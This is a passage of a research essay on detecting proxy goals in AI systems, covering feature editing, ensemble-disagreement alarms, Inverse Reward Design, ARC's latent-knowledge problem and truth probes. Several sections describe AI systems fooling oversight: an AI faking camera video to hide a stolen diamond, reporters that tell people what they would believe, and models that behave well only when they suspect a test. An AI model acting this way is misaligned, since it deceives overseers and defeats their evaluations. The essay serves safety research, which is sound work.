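$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}).$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction that ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise, $f_i$ is how active it is, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the features miss. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and kept the 67 with the largest estimated effects.

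The researchers then read through texts that activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to a person's profession. They decided that 55 were not, including features that promote female-associated words, and switched those off. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original confounded biographies. They tested each version on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

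| | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst-group accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After retraining as well | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

This nearly matches what a classifier with balanced labels can do. Unlike methods that start from a suspected proxy, it also did not require anyone to think of gender beforehand. Recognising an irrelevant feature is often easier than predicting that a model will use it.

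But the 67 judgements about relevance still contain outside information. The training labels fit "male or female" as well as they fit "professor or nurse", so a designer who wanted to classify gender could have inspected the same features, switched off the ones about professions and retrained on the same biographies. Marks and colleagues make much the same point when they say the basic problem with unintended signals is that nobody intended them, however well they predict the labels.

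Automating the judgements changes how this information is supplied, but it is still needed. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with a language model, or with a small classifier trained to detect the unwanted signal. The language model needs some information about the task to judge what is irrelevant, and someone must name the signal and label examples of it to train the classifier. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a faster successor that requires fewer features than the original method, but the researchers still pick out the gender-related ones by hand.

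A feature's relevance won't always be so easy to judge. A feature that responds to words about caring for people might reflect what nurses do, how biographers write about women, or both. Inspecting features may also miss some of the model's activity. In Pythia-70M, the features failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variance.

A more ambitious version of the objection is that a capable language model has learned a lot about what people want, so an inspector might find the designer's intention represented inside it. That seems possible and could be very useful. The information would have come from the human writing the model learned from, or from a description of the task, rather than from the confounded labels. The model would probably also represent what a careless labeller would say and what would earn a high score. All three could fit the training examples equally well, so someone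 would still have to identify which one the designer meant.

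## Using disagreement as an alarm

A designer may be unable to choose between the candidates before deployment, perhaps because nobody has suspected the proxy or because the photographs that would expose it don't exist yet. The designer can still run several models and treat a disagreement between them as a warning. If one model labels a photograph "cow" and another labels it "camel", someone should look at the photograph before the system acts on either label.

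To set this up, the designer trains $K$ models on the same labelled data, deploys one and keeps the rest as a check. A simple measure of disagreement on an input $x$ is the share of pairs of models that give different answers:

$$d(x)=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\,[\,f_i(x)\neq f_j(x)\,].$$

With five models and two classes, disagreement is 0 when all the models give the same answer, 0.4 when one differs from the rest and 0.6 when two do. The designer measures disagreement on familiar inputs held back from training and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceed. When disagreement on a new input exceeds the threshold, the system stops or asks a person.

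If the models output probabilities, the designer can use a finer measure of disagreement. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, take the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtract the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one model is certain of "cow" and another is certain of "camel", the result is 1 bit. If both give each animal 50%, the result is 0, because both models are unsure but their predictions are identical.

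A designer can also search for disagreement on a batch of new inputs. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) tests a method called Detectron, which, much like D-BAT, trains a "critic" to disagree with the deployed model on new, unlabelled inputs. If the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on familiar data, the method flags the batch as harmful. Some test batches contained only 10 heart-disease records.

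### Four possible cases

| | Deployed model right | Deployed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Models disagree** | Alarm, at the cost of a check | Alarm that can prevent an error |
| **Models agree** | Correct answer, no alarm | Silent failure |

An alarm shows only that at least two models in the ensemble follow rules that differ on this input. Suppose the deployed model recognises animals and another model recognises backgrounds. A photograph of a cow on sand sets off the alarm even though the deployed model is right. Checking the photograph is still somewhat useful, because the correct label is evidence against the background model. If the deployed model is the one that recognises backgrounds, the same photograph also sets off the alarm, and the check prevents an error. Nobody can tell which case it is until someone supplies the correct label. With more than two classes, the models can disagree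 and all be wrong.

When the models agree, there is no alarm, whether they share the intended rule or a wrong one. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) measures shared errors with "average wrong agreement", the share of all pairwise comparisons in which two models give the same wrong answer. In its worked example, five models answer three inputs, which makes 30 comparisons, and 12 of these are shared errors, so the value is 0.4. But this calculation needs the correct answers, which a designer doesn't have at deployment.

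### When every model has learned the proxy

Suppose each of five models independently learns the proxy with probability 0.9, and otherwise learns the intended rule. All five learn the proxy with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. If the probability for each model is 0.99, all five learn it 95% of the time. When all five have learned the proxy, testing them on more cows on sand won't raise an alarm about it, because they won't disagree.

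More models help slowly. To bring the chance of a shared wrong rule below 5%, the designer needs

$$K>\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p},$$

where $p$ is each model's probability of learning the proxy. That means 29 models at 0.9 and 299 at 0.99. It also assumes that a single dissenter is enough to set off the alarm. If the designer of the five-model ensemble ignores lone dissenters to avoid false alarms, the chance of silence at $p=0.9$ rises from 59% to 92%.

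These figures are optimistic, because models trained in the same way are rarely independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the architecture and data lead every model to learn the proxy, and a 20% chance that each model has even odds of learning it. Each model still learns the proxy 90% of the time, but all five now learn it about 81% of the time, and adding more models cannot bring that below 80%.

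Examples of such a shared bias are easy to find. All 32 of Teney and colleagues' ordinary networks learned the digit. Models can also inherit a bias from earlier training. Brown and Young trained maze agents on one goal and then on another, and the agents continued to value features of the first goal even when the second goal lacked them. An ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained model could share a bias from pretraining in the same way.

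Making the models differ is therefore usually a better use of resources than training more of them. If a diversification method reduces each model's independent chance of learning the proxy from 0.9 to 0.5, five models will all learn it only 3% of the time.

### When most alarms don't matter

A diverse ensemble raises many false alarms, because its members also disagree about things unrelated to the designer's choice between the intended rule and the proxy. Suppose those two rules give different outputs on 1% of new inputs, and only irrelevant candidate rules disagree on another 20%. Out of 10,000 inputs, 2,100 would set off the alarm, but only 100 of those, or about 5%, would bear on the designer's choice.

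The alarm still saves work. A person who checks alarms at random has to check 62 for a 95% chance of seeing one that matters. Without the alarm, they would have to check 299 inputs. But more than a third of the time, the first 20 alarms they check will all be irrelevant, and by then they may have stopped taking alarms seriously.

Raising the threshold can make this worse, because it can remove the useful alarms first. Suppose one model in an ensemble of ten has learned the intended rule and the other nine have learned the proxy. On a cow on sand, only 9 of the 45 pairs of models disagree, a score of 0.2. A five-to-five split over an irrelevant feature scores 0.56.

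Setting the threshold so that only 1% of familiar inputs exceed it doesn't prevent this either, because 21% of new inputs still might. In Rubinstein and colleagues' most diverse ensemble, the five members each gave a different answer even to ordinary photographs, so an alarm based on their disagreement would sound almost constantly.

Even if most individual alarms are irrelevant, the designer may find a pattern in a large set of them. Alavi used a language model to look for proxies, which required labels to find the classifier's errors. Alavi also tried replacing those errors with images on which the classifier had low confidence and disagreed with a copy trained from another seed. On three datasets with three seeds each, this confirmed exactly the same proxies as the version with labels. But the pool of images has to include some on which the proxy fails. For another dataset, the pool had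 no images from unfamiliar locations and the classifier made almost no errors on the pool, so there was very little to compare.

### One agent's own uncertainty

Using a single model's uncertainty as the alarm would take less compute than using an ensemble. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They ran the usual agent, trained with the coin at the right-hand end, on 1,000 levels with moved coins. Another agent, trained on such levels, stood in for a human expert. At each call for help, this second agent chose the first agent's next action.

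The agent asked for help when its uncertainty crossed a threshold. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities or raw scores the agent gave its possible actions, and set the thresholds on familiar levels. For example, they might set a threshold so that the agent's confidence in its highest-rated action fell below it in 20% of familiar time steps. In the new levels, the agent then asked for help in very close to 20% of time steps too. Its confidence was apparently about the same whether or not the coin had moved.

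The agent got the coin more often with any of the five measures than without help, and the measures did not differ significantly from one another. But it asked for help mostly after reaching the far wall, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, so it had usually made its mistake by the time it asked.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which learns what familiar levels look like and triggers a request for help when something looks unusual. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on raw images of the game, perhaps because a coin takes up few pixels. Yet an agent that requested help at random times did about as well as one with the anomaly detector, and significantly better than one that used any of the five uncertainty measures. This is probably because random requests bring in the expert early in a level, before the agent has passed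 the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, they trained two networks to decide when to ask, this time on the test levels themselves and with the expert available. One received the raw images and the other the agent's internal features:

| Input to the network | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

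Both did far better than every earlier method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The network with raw images had learned to ask when it saw a coin. The other tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many of the coins were on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a network that couldn't detect coins.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn every reward by going right, so it didn't need to keep track of coins. The evidence is indirect, since a network can represent something faintly without using it, and Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than an agent blind to it. But the explanation fits the timing of the requests, because an agent that has learned "go right" isn't uncertain when it passes a coin.

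The same explanation suggests that an ensemble of five such agents would fail at the same moment, because all five would agree on moving right. The alarm can sound in time only if at least one member responds to coins.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by an overlapping team, compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask in 19 environments. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, and no method came first in more than 3 environments. Networks trained on the test conditions did better in 15 of the 19 environments when they received raw observations than when they received only the agent's internal information. In many of these environments, the new levels were harder versions of the old ones, so the results are more about agents that lack skill than about agents with the wrong goal.

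### Whether models trained alike give different answers

Language models have shown more of the divergence that an alarm needs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On familiar kinds of sentences, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

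They then tested the models on HANS, which targets superficial cues such as word overlap. "The doctor visited the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer visited the doctor" but doesn't imply it. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the models. An ensemble that included models from both ends of this range would have given many useful alarms.

But disagreement would rarely have flagged errors on passives. Given "The student was stopped by the doctor", nearly every model wrongly accepted "The student stopped the doctor" as following from it. The best of the 100 models got 4% of such pairs right and the average was 1%, so five typical models would all be wrong on about 95% of them. Disagreement would also have missed errors on familiar sentences, where all 100 models gave the wrong answer to 526 of 9,815 examples. That is about a third of a typical model's errors, although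 McCoy and colleagues think some of those examples have the wrong label.

Whether models diverge can depend on a single training setting. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly: "there are as many closing brackets as opening ones" and "the brackets are properly nested". A string such as ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second.

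Sixty of the models had one layer and were trained with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. All 60 learned to count, despite different seeds and data orders. If nesting is the intended rule, an ensemble of these models, of any size, would be wrong on every distinguishing string and never raise an alarm.

Without weight decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer models instead based their answers for the new strings on the first bracket alone. Five models picked at random from these 30 would include both kinds more than 90% of the time. They would then disagree on the roughly 55% of new strings that begin with a closing bracket, so an alarm would sound even though none of the five had learned nesting. On the other 45%, all five would give the same wrong answer.

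Deeper models varied much more. In some cases, changing only the starting weights or the data order shifted a model's rejection rate for badly nested strings by over 90 percentage points. One-layer models never learned nesting and two-layer models tended to learn it, so a designer could get more useful disagreement by mixing depths than by adding seeds.

Li and colleagues also found a way to look for differences between models before any distinguishing string appears. In some of the deeper models, part of the attention mechanism tracked violations of nesting, and this was visible on familiar strings. Of the models with this pattern, 96% mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings, and 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had the pattern. But to discover this link, Li and colleagues needed many models whose behaviour on distinguishing strings they already knew.

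Wimmer and colleagues' experiment suggests that models with the same wrong rule can still disagree. They sorted handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes, gave each class its own colour, and trained ensembles of three networks on them. Then they tested the networks on uncoloured zeros, which belong to none of the classes. The networks were almost fully confident and contradicted each other on virtually all the zeros. When the training digits had no colour, the zeros were just as unfamiliar, but the networks fully disagreed on only a few.

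Wimmer and colleagues took this to mean that the networks had learned conflicting rules. All three may instead have learned the colour and given arbitrary answers when there was none. That would explain why their accuracy on uncoloured digits from the familiar classes was only 41%, when guessing gives 33%. If so, the alarm works when the proxy cue is missing, as with a cow in front of a white wall, but the networks would presumably agree on a zero painted red. The effect was also fragile. When the cue was one coloured pixel in every training image, the networks disagreed less, and they began to agree again later in training.

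More recent models still diverge. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model from the same starting weights with six different seeds. The resulting word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on familiar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on the other collection, so ordinary validation would have picked the wrong model. When Ginjala and colleagues used about twice as much training data, with more variety, the seed had less effect on differences between demographic groups, but the effect didn't disappear.

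Pretraining may leave less room for such disagreement. *PolyPythias* (2025) analyses 50 pretraining runs of small language models and finds that training is highly consistent across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) finds that larger models trained from different seeds grew more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never did. This result averages over many predictions, so the models can still differ in rare situations. But a designer can't count on seeds alone to make large models disagree, and even models from different developers share some errors.

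### Acting before anyone has chosen

After an alarm, the simplest response is to ask someone or do nothing. Asking works well if a person is available and knows the answer, and doing nothing works well if a delay is harmless.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, analysed how often an agent needs to ask for help when one mistake can be irreparable. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps, so a low average error rate isn't enough.

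They assume throughout that advice carries over between similar inputs:

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Here $\mu$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$. The closer $x'$ is to $x$, the safer it is to use the mentor's action for $x'$ when the input is $x$.

This assumption is not enough by itself. In the worst case, any agent that asks its mentor for help on an ever smaller share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, then the share of steps on which the agent asks for help and the gap between its overall safety and the mentor's can both approach zero over time.

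The assumption that similar inputs call for similar actions is hard to meet when an agent has learned a proxy. Two CoinRun levels that differ only in the position of the coin are nearly identical as images, and perhaps even more similar in the features of an agent that ignores coins, yet the best action can be completely different. Plaut and colleagues require only that the assumption hold in some representation, but the agent has to be able to compare inputs in that representation.

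### Inverse Reward Design

An agent that can neither ask nor wait can look for an action that is acceptable under every candidate goal. The ACE agent that pursued both goals in CoinRun did something like this. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a more general method.

In their example, a robot has to reach a target. The designer expects dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly while staying off the grass. The designer forgets that there might be lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally has no reason to avoid lava, and drives through it.

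Inverse Reward Design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights on features such as grass and dirt, $w^{*}$ the intended weights, and $\phi(\xi)$ the features of a route $\xi$. Then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^{*})\propto\exp\!\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right),$$

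where the average covers the routes that the robot would take in the training environment if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^{*}$. No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava has no effect on the formula. A reward that penalises lava heavily therefore remains as likely as it was before the designer wrote anything.

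The robot then draws a sample of possible weights and picks the route with the best worst case:

$$\xi^{*}=\arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_{w}\ w^{\top}\phi(\xi).$$

Suppose each step scores −1, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes 9 steps. If the lava could be worth anything from −10 to +10, the direct route scores −5 on average, which beats the detour's −9, so a robot that maximised the average would drive into the lava. In the worst case, though, the direct route scores −15, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

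Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested a case of perfect confounding, in which a robot's two sensors always agreed about the terrain in training. In the new environment, one sensor read some squares as the target and the other read them as grass. A robot that followed the written reward could head for these squares. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified, without having to work out which sensor the designer had meant to rely on.

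The method still avoided lava when the robot had only raw readings and no separate signal for lava. It did worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

### Where caution breaks down

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid as if it were lava. They expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions, which would bring in outside information that caution does not use.

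Caution also fails if the intended goal isn't among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that add up weighted features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each square, probably no set of weights would express "avoid lava but not grass". A route could then look safe under every candidate and still be disastrous.

Even with the right candidates, the robot's choice can depend on where each candidate's zero is set. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one candidate and 1 under another, while B is worth 8 and 2. The worst case is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the robot picks B. If we instead measure values relative to A, the ranking of the two actions under each candidate stays the same. But A is now worth 0 under both, while B is worth −2 under the first and 1 under the second. B's worst case is now lower than A's, so the robot picks A.

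The designer therefore has to choose a reference point. If it is the robot's starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in training, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation. They also found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more reliable than taking it over a whole route, where a single sampled reward has to assign low values to every kind of terrain at once. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists similar options for a later version of the method.

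Sometimes no action is acceptable. A driverless car that stops on a motorway because its models disagree may cause the accident it was trying to avoid. Adding candidates makes it more likely that no acceptable action remains, because each one can rule out more actions. If each candidate independently rejects 5% of actions, about 36% of actions are acceptable to all of 20 candidates, and fewer than 1% are acceptable to all of 100.

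## What changes in advanced AI systems

Most of the evidence about disagreement alarms comes from small networks and from mistakes that a person can easily recognise, such as mislabelling a photograph of a cow on sand. An alarm will work as well in an advanced AI system only if the models make different mistakes, at least one model follows the intended concept, people can tell which model is right, and developers' tests resemble real use. Recent work gives reasons to doubt each of these conditions. However, advanced systems have an advantage over small networks because they already contain a great deal of information about what people want.

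### Whether language models make different mistakes

A developer who worries that copies of one model will share a wrong rule could use models from several companies instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps, using answers from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The first had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the second had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% of the time on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time.

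So when two models on the smaller leaderboard are both wrong, comparing their answers exposes the mistake only 40% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

Models from the same company tended to share more errors, and so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, the fitted regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each model is one standard deviation more accurate, the prediction rises to about 74%, while sharing a company adds only 2 percentage points. On the larger leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points and sharing a company adds about 7.

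Errors in the answer keys could explain some of this. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one, and the study will count that as a shared error. But answer-key errors can't easily explain why a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, showed the same link with accuracy.

Shared errors also matter when developers use one model to grade another, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model will mark the mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each grader they tried overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company.

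Correlations seem even stronger in forecasting, though the main figure is hard to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Each forecast's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between each pair of models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

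The trouble is that both errors in a pair subtract the same outcome, so they rise and fall together even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose two forecasters guess independently of each other and of the outcome. If their guesses have variance $v$ and the outcomes have variance $w$, the correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{w}{v+w}.$$

If 30% of the events happen, $w$ is 0.21. Guesses with a standard deviation of 0.2 have a variance of 0.04, which gives a correlation of 0.84. The comparison with people therefore means little unless the human figures come from similar questions and the same measure. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias than the correlation.

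Shared factual errors are only indirect evidence of shared goals. Two models can have the same false belief about a treaty and pursue different goals, or get every fact right and pursue the same proxy goal. The evidence is indirect because it depends on shared errors and shared goals having the same causes, which they could. Spiro suggests that the models' errors may converge because companies train on overlapping web text, use similar architectures and adjust their models with similar human feedback. That feedback also shapes what a model tries to do. A direct test would put models from several companies in situations where the intended and proxy goals call for different actions, and count how often they all choose the proxy.

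Spiro also found that the average errors human forecasters made across five topics before the release of ChatGPT had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors. Five topics are very few, but models that learn from human writing could plausibly inherit human mistakes. If they do, asking a person to settle a disagreement or label more examples won't expose the mistakes that people and models share.

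### When people cannot supply the right label

The non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies an extreme version of this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the AI has to work out that the swap or interference will happen, so that information is somewhere inside it.

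The researchers want to extract that information by training a "reporter", an extra output that uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People label the training examples, which include only situations simple enough for them to judge. Two reporters fit these labels. The intended one, the "direct translator", gives the answer that the AI's own prediction implies. The other, the "human simulator", works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that answer.

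| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the video shows it | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the video | "No" | "Yes" |

In the cow and camel example, a person could label the photograph that distinguishes the models, but in the vault example, the situations that distinguish them are those where a person gives the wrong answer. If the designer used active querying, the labeller would watch the faked video and answer "yes", which would select the human simulator.

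Mistakes in the training labels have the same effect. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a trick fools them in 10. All ten wrong labels fit the human simulator and contradict the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues conclude that if training needs 10,000 examples, the error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000, and if it needs a billion, the labels have to be almost perfect. They suggest penalising a reporter only for answers that people are confident are wrong, and training another AI to point out how a labeller might be mistaken. They think such measures could work, but they are more worried that even with perfect labels the two reporters have exactly the same loss, so inductive bias decides between them.

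### Looking for a property that favours the truth

Much of the ARC report therefore looks for a property of the reporters, besides their fit to the labels, that would favour the direct translator. Speed is one possibility, since simulating a person's reasoning might take longer than translating. But simulating might be quicker if the AI's picture of the world is far more complicated than a person's.

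Training could also check whether a reporter's answers make sense together. Suppose that actions with some innocent-looking feature interfere with the camera 49% of the time and protect the diamond 1% of the time, and that people don't know about the interference. The diamond looks safe in about half of these cases. People think interference and successful protection are equally rare, so when the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports interference in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but almost never both. If the two reports were unrelated, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports no such link, so a penalty for unexplained links would count against the simulator.

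However, a human simulator could adjust its answers to remove the link, and Christiano and colleagues argue that in some cases this could take less computation than translating. They found no method that worked in every case they could imagine, but Christiano put the chance that a fully general solution exists at about 50%.

A property that reliably picked out the direct translator would be the most serious challenge yet to the claim that choosing a rule takes outside information, because it could work without any labels from situations where the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers. But researchers would have adopted the property because they want true answers rather than believable ones, and that decision would itself be outside information. A lawyer who wanted to predict what a jury will believe would need the human simulator and would have to reject the same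 property. Still, the designer would have to supply that information only once, which would be much more practical than labelling each case.

### Many reporters and one dissenter

Without such a property, a designer can train many reporters and hope that one of them is a direct translator. A reader of the ARC report proposed training many different mappings from the AI's concepts to human ones, and investigating whenever even one reports that the diamond is gone. Christiano broadly agreed, but said the idea works only if training hasn't pushed any of the reporters to give alarming answers or to differ for the sake of differing.

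The report recommends such an ensemble for anyone who had to handle a powerful AI at short notice. A reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely learned something like human simulation, and a human simulator outputs "the diamond is safe" whenever a person would think so. If one reporter outputs "the diamond is gone" when no person would think that, it has most likely detected something real, so its answer is worth taking seriously even if every other reporter disagrees.

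Training reporters to disagree removes the reason to treat a dissent as evidence of tampering. Suppose that tampering occurs in 1% of cases. If at least one ordinary reporter dissents in 50% of the tampered cases and 1% of the others, a dissent raises the probability of tampering from 1% to about 34%. Now suppose the designer trains the reporters to disagree, using a method like D-BAT, and at least one dissents in 95% of cases whether or not anyone has tampered. A dissent then leaves the probability at 1%.

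Ordinary training tends to produce many copies of one rule, and the methods that produce different rules can make dissent meaningless. Christiano and colleagues suggest getting variety instead by training reporters with different combinations of penalties, and on labels from different people who might make different mistakes. Some reporters would learn from a small set of extremely careful labels. These methods don't reward a reporter for disagreeing, but they aren't guaranteed to produce a direct translator.

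The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* explains why several ways of using many or varied reporters can fail. One family of proposals rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer to a real video and a perfect fake. But a reporter could make its answers vary a great deal without being any more truthful, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video.

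Another proposal is to give each reporter a random part of the AI's internal state, in the hope that some parts will be enough for translating but not for simulating a person. This fails if simulating a person requires much less of the internal state than translating does, because nearly every part that allows translation will also allow simulation.

Some entrants suggested keeping the reporters that agree with the rest of the ensemble, instead of looking for dissent. The Alignment Research Center responds that agreement can help only if the ensemble already contains direct translators, and that getting even one would solve most of the problem. If training favours human simulators, the reporters that agree with each other will be human simulators.

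### Whether the truth is among the candidates

These arguments concern imagined systems, but researchers have also tried to find truth inside real language models without labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods for this, including ensembles of "truth probes". A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The researchers asked a model whether a statement was true, added "Yes" in one version and "No" in the other, and recorded the activity for each. They then subtracted the average effect of the added word, hoping that most of the remaining difference would depend on whether the statement was true.

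A single probe corresponds to one direction in this activity, and the most prominent direction may track something other than truth. The ensembles therefore combined 128 or 256 probes. Some used random directions, and others used principal components, which are the directions along which the recorded differences vary most. One way of combining the probes needs no labels. It adds them one by one and reverses any probe that disagrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the statements.

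One test of this used political claims that had one label for truth and another, unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked about truth, the answers of every method except the ensembles of principal components matched political leaning better than truth. The ensembles' result is encouraging because no one had specified that political leaning was the wrong feature. But it didn't carry over to a set of online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the same kind of ensemble gave answers that matched toxicity about as closely as they matched explicitness, or more closely.

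The methods did worse when the competing feature was more prominent. The researchers took pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a cue to one at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the cue was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, and most lost less than 2 when it was a change of grammatical tense.

An ensemble that fails like this may still contain a probe that tracks truth, because these methods add up votes and the other probes may have outvoted it. ARC's rule of investigating any dissent would mean examining that probe's vote, but with 256 probes, at least one would dissent on almost every statement, and someone would have to work out which dissenting votes to take seriously.

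The probes also need outside information to identify which statements are true, since even a probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones doesn't show which group is which. For the methods without labels, Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction scored better against the correct answers. A user without correct answers would need another way to tell which group is true.

A method's confidence gives little warning that it has found the wrong feature. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer, and found that the methods were about as confident on the opinions as on the maths. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that one method ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. The researchers could see this because they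 had made the dataset. A company using such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people can't detect would have no correct answers to compare with, and might learn of the failure only after a disaster.

The experiments used fairly old models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and left out methods that retrain the model itself. A larger model might represent truth more prominently, but it might also give more prominence to what people believe.

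### When a model recognises a test

Developers can also look for a shared wrong rule by building situations where it would lead to different behavior than the intended one. The CoinRun agent could not tell that a level with a moved coin was a test, but more advanced systems may suspect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 that considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

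A model that can suspect it is being tested creates a new kind of perfect confounding. The rules "behave well" and "behave well if this might be a test" lead to the same behaviour in every test the model suspects. Suppose a model followed the second rule and misbehaved in 10% of the situations it took to be real. If it suspected 96% of the tests, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of all tests. Comparing several models wouldn't help if they all recognised the test, since they would all behave well and the comparison would show no disagreement.

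In 2021, Christiano and colleagues thought that ensembles and their other practical measures would almost certainly fail for models large enough to search for high-scoring answers themselves. Such a model would probably be able to tell whether an input could have appeared in training, and might act quite differently on inputs that could not have.

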